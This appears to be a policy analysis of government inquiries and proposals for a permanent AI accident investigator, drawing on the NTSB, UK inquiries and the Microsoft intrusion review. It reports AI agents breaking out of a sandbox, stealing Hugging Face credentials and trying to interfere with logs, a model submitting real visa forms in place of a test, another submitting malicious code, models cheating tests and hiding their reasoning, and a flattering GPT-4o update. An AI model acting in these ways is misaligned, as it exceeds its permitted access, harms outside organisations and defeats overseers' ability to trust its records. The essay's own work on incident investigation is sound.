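Recipients of recommendations can move quickly when the danger is obvious. In 2018 the NTSB urged the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people couldn't easily release, and the FAA did so three days later. Other recommendations stall even after a widely publicized accident. The NTSB made 50 recommendations over the midair collision that killed 67 people in Washington, and six months later, in July 2026, it complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps involved.

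The adoption rate also doesn't count changes that companies make before anyone sends a recommendation. The NTSB recorded 356 such changes in 2025. One followed a streetcar derailment in Somerville, Massachusetts. Investigators couldn't tell why the operator had passed a double-red signal because the streetcar had no cameras. They pointed this out to the transit agency, which began installing cameras on all its streetcars the next April.

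### British public inquiries

British ministers can set up a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, but no one has to act on its conclusions. In September 2024 a House of Lords committee reviewed the system in *Public Inquiries: Enhancing Public Trust*. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*, the committee found that inquiries often fail, mainly because the government is free to ignore them.

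A House of Lords committee recommended changes to the inquiry system in 2014, and in 2024 the Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee called successive governments' failure to make them "inexcusable", according to 5 Essex Chambers' *What's on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?* (2024). The 2024 committee proposed a timetable for each inquiry and a parliamentary committee to monitor what happens to recommendations, according to UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024). The government agreed with all its principal recommendations in February 2025, the committee's chair, Philip Norton, said in UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). But Norton warned the Lords that April that there was still no way to make sure a government acts on recommendations it has accepted, Civil Service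 World reported.

The committee's conclusion is a well-informed judgment, not a measure of how many recommendations the government adopted. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, came closer to measuring the problem in *How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change* (2017). It found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990, though the government may have acted on some of the other 62.

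Ignoring a recommendation can have serious consequences. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. A coroner recommended in 2013 that the government review its fire-safety guidance, including the part on fire spreading over outside walls. The government had not finished that review when fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in 2017 and killed 72 people. A prompt review would have been a chance to fix the problem, though it might not have saved them, since the government could have written weak guidance or builders could have ignored it.

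### What congressional investigations change

Political scientists have mostly studied how congressional investigations affect presidents. In *Investigating the President* (2014), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler examined more than 3,500 investigative hearings from 1953 to 2006. They found that 20 extra days of hearings in a month were associated with a drop of about 2.5 percentage points in the president's approval rating. In their survey experiment, people took an accusation more seriously if it came from a congressional committee. A hearing can therefore affect public opinion even when it reveals nothing new, because it gives known facts more weight.

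Brian Feinstein came closer to the fourth test in *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018). He compared federal agency problems that drew oversight hearings with similar problems that did not, and found that those with hearings were less likely to recur. Committees may have picked problems that agencies could fix easily, which would make hearings look more effective than they are. Unlike OpenAI, agencies also depend on Congress for their budgets, so an AI company probably has less reason to change after a hearing.

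Other research supports the complaint that these investigations are political. In *Divided We Quarrel* (2009), David Parker and Matthew Dull found that House investigations of the executive branch were more frequent and lasted longer when the president's opponents controlled the House. A politically motivated committee can still uncover real wrongdoing, but which party controls it may affect how likely a company is to be investigated.

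### The review of the Microsoft intrusion

The closest precedent for an official study of the Hugging Face incident is a report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private security experts that advised the Department of Homeland Security. The board could not issue fines or subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

In May and June 2023 hackers with ties to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems let in anyone with a digital pass that carried the right signature, and the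 key let the hackers sign their own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and business accounts too.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, when Microsoft had not, and an alert that the department's staff had written helped confirm it the next day. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. The Commerce Department had not bought that license, so when Microsoft told the department about the intrusion, it could not look back to see what the hackers had done.

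Homeland Security announced the review in August 2023. The panel interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft's competitors Google, Amazon and Oracle. Microsoft provided extensive briefings and written answers, and the panel praised the company's "full cooperation". The panel finished its report in March 2024.

The panel concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had stopped replacing its signing keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not built an automatic system to replace them or an alert for old keys, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. The strongest part of the report is its comparison with other companies, which shows that at least one other major cloud provider already used each of the main protections the panel recommended. This makes it hard to argue that they were impractical. The panel also blamed Microsoft's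 security culture and urged its leaders to consider delaying new features until they had made substantial security improvements.

But the panel never found out how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had considered 46 explanations, including a quantum computer and a dishonest insider, but lacked the logs to determine which was right. Subpoena power would not have helped, because the logs did not exist. The report only partly passes the second test. It explains why one stolen key could do so much damage and why Microsoft missed it, but other companies can't learn from the theft itself.

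The report did clearly better at uncovering new facts. In September 2023, Microsoft published a blog post with a likely explanation for the theft: a 2021 system crash had left a copy of the key in a file that ended up on a less secure network. Soon afterward, Microsoft realized it had found no such file containing the key. It told the panel so in November but left the post unchanged, arguing that the errors were "not material". The panel disagreed, because customers who believed the explanation would think Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. After repeated questions, Microsoft corrected the post on March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on the panel's report.

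### What Microsoft did next

In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and its chief executive told staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted.

Microsoft's security improvements can't all be credited to the panel. The company announced its main security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the panel's report. Rob Joyce, a panel member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to fix old weaknesses, but didn't try to separate the effect of the report from that of the breach.

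It is even harder to say whether Microsoft's customers became safer. In July 2025 attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The answer to the fourth test depends on whether this counts as a repeat. It could count as one because Microsoft had again left its customers exposed, or as an unrelated event because the product and the weakness were different and nobody had stolen a signing key.

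### The dismissal of the panel

The panel's next review concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against at least nine telecommunications companies. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this panel. An official memo gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

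The department dismissed every committee, so the panel's dismissal is weak evidence that anyone objected to its findings. Mark Green, the Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that the new leadership should be free to decide the panel's future. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, feared that the president would fill the panel with loyalists. The dismissal stopped the review. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that one former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch. Another said the panel had taken a few years to work out how to investigate.

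A Homeland Security official told senators in February 2025 that the department would bring the panel back "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May a group of senators sent a letter demanding that the department do so immediately (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). The administration had kept the executive order that created the panel but had not appointed new members, according to Lawfare.

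### How long a study can take

The FTC was much slower when it studied social media. In December 2020 it ordered nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, to explain within 45 days how they collected and used personal data. Its staff published their report, *A Look Behind the Screens*, in September 2024, three years and nine months after the orders.

The study passed the first test. In 129 pages, it described how companies gathered data even about people who had no account, and how some kept data that users had asked them to delete. But much of this information was about practices from 2019 and 2020. By the time the study was published, Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta, and Twitter, another of the nine companies, had changed owners and become X.

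That pace would be too slow for AI. An equally long study that began in March 2023, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4, would have ended in December 2026, three months after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Its findings about how companies make decisions might still hold, but those about what a model can do would be out of date. Evidence can also become unavailable within weeks, as happened with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

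### How the AI inquiries compare

The table applies the first three tests to the main official inquiries into AI companies. It omits the fourth because nobody could measure it yet. "Unfinished" means investigators had not announced a final outcome by early December 2026.

| Inquiry | New facts | Cause | Changes adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy on ChatGPT, 2023–24 | OpenAI had not notified the regulator of a data breach | Legal violations only | Age confirmation and a way to refuse use of personal data in training |
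| FTC on OpenAI, from 2023 (unfinished) | None published | None published | None announced |
| FTC study of companion chatbots, from 2025 (unfinished) | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Ofcom on Grok, 2026 (open in February) | None by February | None by February | X restricted Grok before any finding |
| Canada's talks with OpenAI, 2026 | The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account | OpenAI's explanation only | OpenAI promised to alert police more readily |
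| Florida on ChatGPT and violence, 2026 (unfinished) | Mostly allegations | Alleged | None yet |
| 42 states on ChatGPT, 2026 (unfinished) | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| House Democrats' letters, 2026 (unfinished) | How an Anthropic model misjudged its situation | Anthropic's explanation only | Neither company published its logs |
| Senate inquiry and hearing, 2026 (unfinished) | Few | None | A bill in preparation |
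| Alabama on OpenAI, 2026 (unfinished) | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Delaware on OpenAI, 2026 (unfinished) | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| California on OpenAI, 2026 (unfinished) | OpenAI's admission of over 80 losses of control | Alleged | None yet |
| FTC on AI incidents, 2026 (unfinished) | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| European Commission on OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 (unfinished) | OpenAI had not filed a required report | None yet | None yet |

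The cause column is the weakest because it contains companies' own explanations, allegations and legal violations, but no independent technical account from any government. The outside review by researchers from METR and Redwood, which OpenAI allowed voluntarily, explained more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than all 14 inquiries combined.

That comparison is partly unfair because the first official letter about Hugging Face went out only in late July 2026. The Microsoft review took seven months, which was fast, and the Uber investigation took 20. The comparison is fair for the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, which began in 2023.

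The count of 14 inquiries overstates how many separate attempts there are to find out what went wrong in July, because some inquiries overlap and others cover different subjects. Six of the 16 requests in Alabama's subpoena repeat the earlier letter from 15 attorneys general almost word for word, according to The Next Web. eWeek reported that the 42 states want records on ChatGPT's advertising, its handling of health data and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, none of which would help explain a breakout.

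### How strong is the skeptical case?

A skeptic could make three complaints about these inquiries: they are slow, they are political, and they depend on what the company supplies.

The complaint about speed applies to the FTC, but some investigators are faster. The panel that reviewed Microsoft's breach worked quickly even though it couldn't compel anyone to cooperate, perhaps because it had only one incident to explain and didn't have to prove a case. The FTC's chatbot study has had compulsory orders from the start but has progressed much more slowly.

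Politics is a more serious problem, more because politicians decide which investigations continue than because it biases the findings. Republicans and Democrats both pressed OpenAI for much the same information in August. But a new administration ended the Salt Typhoon review in a day, and nobody outside the FTC knows whether the 2023 investigation of OpenAI continued under that administration.

The strongest complaint about these inquiries is that they depend on the company for evidence. Microsoft cooperated fully, but the panel still couldn't explain how the hackers got the key. California had a subpoena but says it received mostly blog posts and redacted messages. The legal power to demand records helps only if the records exist and the investigator can enforce the demand, and enforcement takes months.

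Inquiries are usually credited with making companies admit things and publish more, and they have produced admissions. Microsoft withdrew its confident account of the theft because the panel kept asking about it. OpenAI gave California a figure for its losses of control that it had apparently never made public. Anthropic told House Democrats how one of its models had talked itself out of a correct conclusion. In each case, an official asked a specific question that the company had not chosen to answer publicly.

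There is less evidence that inquiries push companies to publish. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach and announced the outside review before the first known official letter, though it may have expected such letters and acted to pre-empt them. Alabama's subpoena came too close in time to OpenAI's technical report to have prompted it.

So far, these inquiries have been better at checking a company's account of an incident than at independently establishing what happened. Those checks are still useful because a company that expects officials to compare its public statements with its records has a reason to be careful about what it claims.

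### Does the threat of liability make companies less candid?

A company that could lose a lawsuit has a reason to say less. The best evidence that punishment affects reporting comes from Denmark's aviation law, which protected people who reported. In the law's first year, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports of all kinds, up from very few before. But Denmark made reporting mandatory at the same time, so the protection alone may not explain the increase. The result also may not apply to companies, because the law covered individuals who feared for their jobs, while a company can hire lawyers and may see a fine as an ordinary cost.

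The evidence on companies comes mostly from interviews. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told a company's investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, and limited who could see the results, because they worried that a court might make the company hand over the findings. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that fear of lawsuits can keep both the company and outsiders from learning about the company's failure.

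CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers on the July breach, but OpenAI still published damaging facts about its staff's response. Legal risk therefore doesn't always stop a company from disclosing such facts, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what its lawyers removed.

Microsoft was similarly cautious with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no power to punish it. The board reports that when it asked about correcting the blog post, Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations would reveal "attorney-client privileged information". A company with nothing to fear from one investigator may still worry that customers, shareholders or another agency will use its answers.

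Companies may also overestimate the legal risk of being open. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in a 2010 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that new malpractice claims fell after the change from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell even more sharply. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may explain only part of the drop. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that admitting mistakes always leads to more lawsuits.

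California's investigation shows how legal pressure can both bring out information and discourage companies from disclosing it. The Attorney General got the figure of 80 by using legal powers that OpenAI had reason to fear. In the complaint, the Attorney General criticizes OpenAI for withholding details that would let others analyze and prevent such incidents. But the Attorney General also seeks a penalty for each violation, so every incident OpenAI describes could add to what it owes.

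## Would a permanent AI accident investigator do better?

A permanent investigator would probably explain AI incidents better than the current inquiries do, if it could make companies preserve evidence and was free to publish its findings. As far as news coverage shows, no bill before Congress in early December 2026 would clearly create one. The main proposals would have models tested before release, put evaluators inside AI companies or bring back a panel that studied cyberattacks.

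### What the proposals would create

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the best-known bill nine months before the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers could not release such a model without taking part, and would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

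The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include any system that operates "beyond the scope intended" by its designers. OpenAI's agents would easily qualify, and so would many ordinary software faults. But officials would use the definition to test how likely such events are, not to find out why one happened. The bill does not require developers to report incidents or keep logs, and it gives the department no express power to question staff. It provides for outside assessments only "to the extent feasible", although Senator Blumenthal's office presented it in September as a source of "mandatory independent auditing".

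Testing under this program might have shown that OpenAI's research model tended to break out of its sandbox, but it would not have shown why staff let the test continue on June 27. The bill could still lead to an investigator, because it would give the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include a new agency. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, which appears to be this one.

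The idea of an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) predates the 2026 incidents. Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) found that the United States had no concerted effort to monitor and document AI incidents. The online essay *The need for an effective AI incident reporting framework* summarizes a recommendation for an independent agency that would look for root causes, as investigators do in transportation and healthcare. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts again called for a new federal investigative agency after the Hugging Face breach.

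*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends making independent investigations mandatory for serious incidents and near misses. This wouldn't necessarily require a new agency, since the law could let accredited private firms investigate. But a firm that developers hire has a reason to please them, and it would need another body's legal powers to get evidence from a developer that refused to provide it.

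Reviving the Cyber Safety Review Board would be quicker, because the administration only has to appoint members. But the board would still lack subpoena power. In 2023 Homeland Security asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. The board's mandate also covers only cyber incidents, so it could study the Hugging Face breach but not an agent that makes unauthorized payments without breaking into anything.

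Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for companies to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made them one of five principles for legislation in November, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and two kinds of limit on the speed of development. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

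An embedded evaluator could have seen the June 27 alert when it came in, whereas the team from METR and Redwood arrived weeks later and had to request its records. An investigation would depend most on evaluators being free to tell the government or the public what they see without the company's permission. A separate investigator would still be useful because evaluators would be poor judges of some incidents. For example, an evaluator who had approved the design of a test would be investigating their own mistake if it failed.

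Two other proposals address wider questions. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a temporary bipartisan commission to work out what the government's role should be, and cites the September 11 commission as a precedent. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Like other enforcers, the department would have trouble getting companies to speak freely.

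### Which incidents would open a case

An investigator needs a rule for choosing cases, and a rule based on harm would miss many useful ones. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, so the incident caused almost no harm, but it is still worth understanding why an agent would substitute a live government website for a broken test.

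A definition in voluntary federal guidance from October would cover this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the government's standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance defines near misses separately. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover the Chinese hacking campaign that used Claude in 2025, although that campaign did far more damage than the visa applications.

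OpenAI reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and no small agency could investigate that many in depth. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident but only significant events in other kinds of transportation, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. An AI investigator could make a similar compromise. It could receive short reports of every control incident and near miss, open a full case whenever an agent breaks into another organization's computers, and choose which of the other incidents to investigate.

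### What companies would have to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) derives the records investigators need from the possible causes of an incident. It divides these causes into system factors, such as training and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or decides badly. All three appear in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, the package server had a route to the internet, and the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

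Each kind of cause leaves different evidence. Investigators can find an agent's mistakes in its log, which may include prompts, reasoning, commands, replies from outside services and the time of each step, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes. The log contains little about training, so investigators also need the developer's documentation and access to the model.

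Investigators also need the exact version of the system, including its instructions. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who had kept only the model, without those instructions, could not have found the cause. Investigators also need to know how the model was trained. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself.

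Records of a model's reasoning are valuable to investigators but may be misleading. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed its plan to cheat a test. The same research also suggests that penalizing a model for such thoughts during training can teach it to hide the behavior. Before relying on these records, investigators would therefore want to know whether the developer had trained the model on its own reasoning.

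The federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and for developers to reconstruct what their agents did, according to Hoefer. This is good advice for OpenAI in particular, because its agents had tried to interfere with logs, as Liu reported from the September hearing. But the guidance is voluntary, and the details are unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among companies as subjects for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.)

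A legal duty would need a retention period, and a year would be a sensible minimum, since Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest break-in. Storage is fairly easy, because a model with a trillion parameters, saved at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Theft is a bigger concern, so sealing a copy on the developer's premises would be safer than moving it to a government office.

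### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

An investigator should be allowed to run the model again, but it probably won't do the same thing twice. A language model usually picks each word partly at random. Developers can reuse the same random numbers, but small rounding differences between computers can still change a word, and a different word early on can lead the agent to take very different actions.

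These differences add up over a long task. If an agent makes 200 choices and a rerun has a 99% chance of matching each one, the chance of matching all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents were also reading one another's messages, so a rerun would have practically no chance of following the same path. Hugging Face has also replaced the stolen credentials, so the environment is no longer the same. If the rerun uses a newer model, its training data may include accounts of the incident.

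Investigators can learn a lot without repeating an incident exactly, by comparing how often something happens under different conditions. They could run the test 100 times with the shared package server and 100 times without it. If agents broke out in 30 runs with the server and two without, the server mattered, even if no run looked much like July's. The UK's AI Security Institute did something like this after an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. In October it reported that telling the model this did not lower the rate of attacks, which makes it less likely that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional.

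A rerun in which nothing happens is weak evidence of safety. If no agent breaks out in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate 100 runs would produce no breakouts about one time in 20. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, and a 3% rate would mean about 300 breakouts.

Reruns can also be dangerous. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance recommends using AI systems to attack a company's own controls only where unplanned actions could not harm critical systems. Investigators would have to build copies of the victim's servers and isolate them from the internet more carefully than OpenAI did. They would also need the original research model, which OpenAI says its staff can no longer use.

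When a rerun is impossible, the best substitute is to compare records from independent sources. Hugging Face logged the agents' actions on its own systems, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. An agent could falsify its own transcript, but it would also have to alter Hugging Face's log to make the two agree. Investigators can also check records of network traffic and the accounts that agents opened on outside services. Staff messages are usually better evidence of people's decisions than anything the model wrote.

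### Trade secrets and working exploits

An AI investigator's files would contain trade secrets, passwords and instructions for breaking into real systems. The NTSB already has rules for sensitive evidence. It can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, but it must first give the company notice and a chance to comment. It cannot release cockpit voice recordings, though it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript.

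The rule on cockpit recordings would suit an agent's reasoning. Investigators could read all of it and publish the passages that explain the event, leaving out the working details of any attack. In the review of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI controlled what the outside team could quote. The main change would be that a public investigator would hear the company's objections and then decide for itself what to publish. The investigator would need to delay publishing some flaws so that the affected companies could fix them, but a fixed limit of perhaps 90 days would stop a company from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely.

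### Whether courts could use the findings

Hoefer points out that a candid report helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and honestly. The protection for NTSB reports would be a natural model, but it covers only lawsuits for damages. California is suing OpenAI for civil penalties and an injunction, so even if an AI investigator's reports had the same protection, the state could still try to use their conclusions against the company.

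Congress could extend the protection to state penalties, though the states would oppose this, but it could not bind the European Commission. A reasonable compromise would protect an investigator's conclusions and what people told it voluntarily, and leave existing logs and messages available to any court. Companies would then risk less by talking to the investigator, but they could not hide a document by handing it over.

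### Who would pay and who would do the work

A permanent AI accident investigator would be cheap by federal standards. Congress gave the NTSB about $140 million in 2024, or roughly $350,000 for each of its 400 or so employees. Most of that goes on staff, and an AI agency's staff would cost more. At twice the NTSB's cost per person, a team of 40 would need about $28 million a year. The review by METR and Redwood also used about $400,000 worth of model access, so ten such cases a year would add about $4 million in computing costs.

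Either taxpayers or developers could pay for a permanent investigator. If developers pay, a fee set by law would be safer than letting a developer hire its own investigator, because the developer could not withdraw the money after an unwelcome report. The Risk Evaluation Act sets no budget for its program and doesn't specify who would pay.

The investigator should also rely less on one company's tools than the METR and Redwood team did. It could use models from at least two developers it is not investigating and have people check a sample of the results.

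### The first 72 hours after the Hugging Face breach

Suppose such an agency had existed in July 2026, with subpoena power, and had counted time from July 20, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files. The table lists what it would have needed.

| Hours | What the investigator would need | From whom | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Notice of the breach, and a contact who can stop deletions | OpenAI | A duty to notify at once, like an airline's after a crash |
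| 0–6 | Frozen copies of the message board, agent transcripts, server disks and staff messages | OpenAI | A preservation duty that starts automatically |
| 0–12 | Logs of the agents' actions, and the OpenAI server address found in them | Hugging Face | Consent, with a subpoena in reserve |
| 6–24 | Records of the outside accounts that agents had used | Cloud and web services | A preservation request under existing law, then a subpoena; usually a warrant or the account holder's consent for stored files |
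| 12–48 | Both models, the exact prompts, the tool code and the test setup | OpenAI | An order to seal copies on OpenAI's premises |
| 24–72 | Interviews about the alerts of June 27 and July 5 | OpenAI's staff | A subpoena for testimony, with protection from retaliation |

Federal agencies already have one of these powers under a 1986 law, which requires an online service to preserve records for 90 days if a government agency asks. Most of the others would need new legislation. A duty to preserve evidence would be the most urgent, because investigators can't recover an erased disk, whereas they can still hold an interview a month late.

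Even this schedule would have started too late to preserve some evidence. OpenAI had rebuilt the package server by July 7, which wiped the agents' message board. Only a rule covering near misses, and therefore the alert of June 27 or July 5, would have required the company to copy the board first.

A report from the victim, Hugging Face, could have started an investigation earlier. The company contacted the FBI before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Liu reported that Kurt Gaudette, the cybersecurity executive who testified in September, wanted a clearer federal point of contact for companies under attack. An investigator that heard from Hugging Face by July 16 could have tried to trace the attack from the company's logs. The agents were turning back to OpenAI's network at about that time, so a prompt warning might have limited the damage there.

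Stopping the agents would still have come first. Investigators should not ask a company to leave a compromised server running so they can watch it. Copying the disk before shutting the machine down usually preserves enough evidence. If the FBI opened a criminal case, it would probably take control of the evidence, so the law would need to guarantee the safety investigator a copy.

The investigator could not have found the cause in three days, but could have secured the records and warned other developers that agents might use a shared package server to reach the internet. The warning would have been useful because OpenAI did not publish its full technical report until August 26.

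### Objections and replies

The first objection is that there are too few comparable accidents to keep a permanent agency busy. The NTSB leads or supports more than 1,000 domestic investigations, many involving similar aircraft that failed in similar ways, while AI developers replace their models every few months. This is a good argument for a small agency, but near misses would give it plenty to study. The Cyber Safety Review Board finished only three reviews in three years, and its report on Microsoft was still useful. Lessons about ignored alerts and badly isolated servers should also last longer than lessons about a particular model, which will go out of date quickly.

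Expertise is a harder problem. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. A permanent investigative agency could borrow companies' engineers to help gather facts, as the NTSB does. Putting specialists in one agency would also be more efficient than having the FTC, California and Alabama each look for people who can read the same logs. The agency would still struggle to hire, and its first few reports would probably be slow.

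Borrowing engineers from AI companies makes it easier for the industry to influence an investigation's findings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. It would help to let companies supply facts but not vote on the cause, and to ban investigators from taking jobs with developers for a year or two after they leave. Publishing the evidence would help more, because outsiders could then check whether a conclusion was too lenient.

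The White House could influence an investigator too. In November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Fixed terms and members from both parties would give an investigator some protection, though the NTSB has both and the president still removed its vice chairman.

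At least 14 official inquiries into AI companies have begun, but none of the agencies involved has to establish why an AI agent escaped. That weakens another possible objection, that a new agency would duplicate existing ones. Congress could instead give the duty to explain escapes, and subpoena power, to the Commerce Department's testing center, which already has technical staff. This would be faster than creating an agency, but developers now volunteer their models for testing, and some might stop if the center could use what it learned from the tests in an investigation. The center's ties to the White House are another reason to keep testing and investigation separate.

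The last objection is that investigations would slow American companies down while China's carried on. They would take up some engineers' time, and a developer might become more cautious about risky tests. But the delay should be small, because an accident investigator like the NTSB cannot block a release or order a pause, as several of the bills would allow. Amodei also notes that the United States has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If someone in the American government knew why such incidents happen, its officials would have more to tell China and could better judge what China told them.
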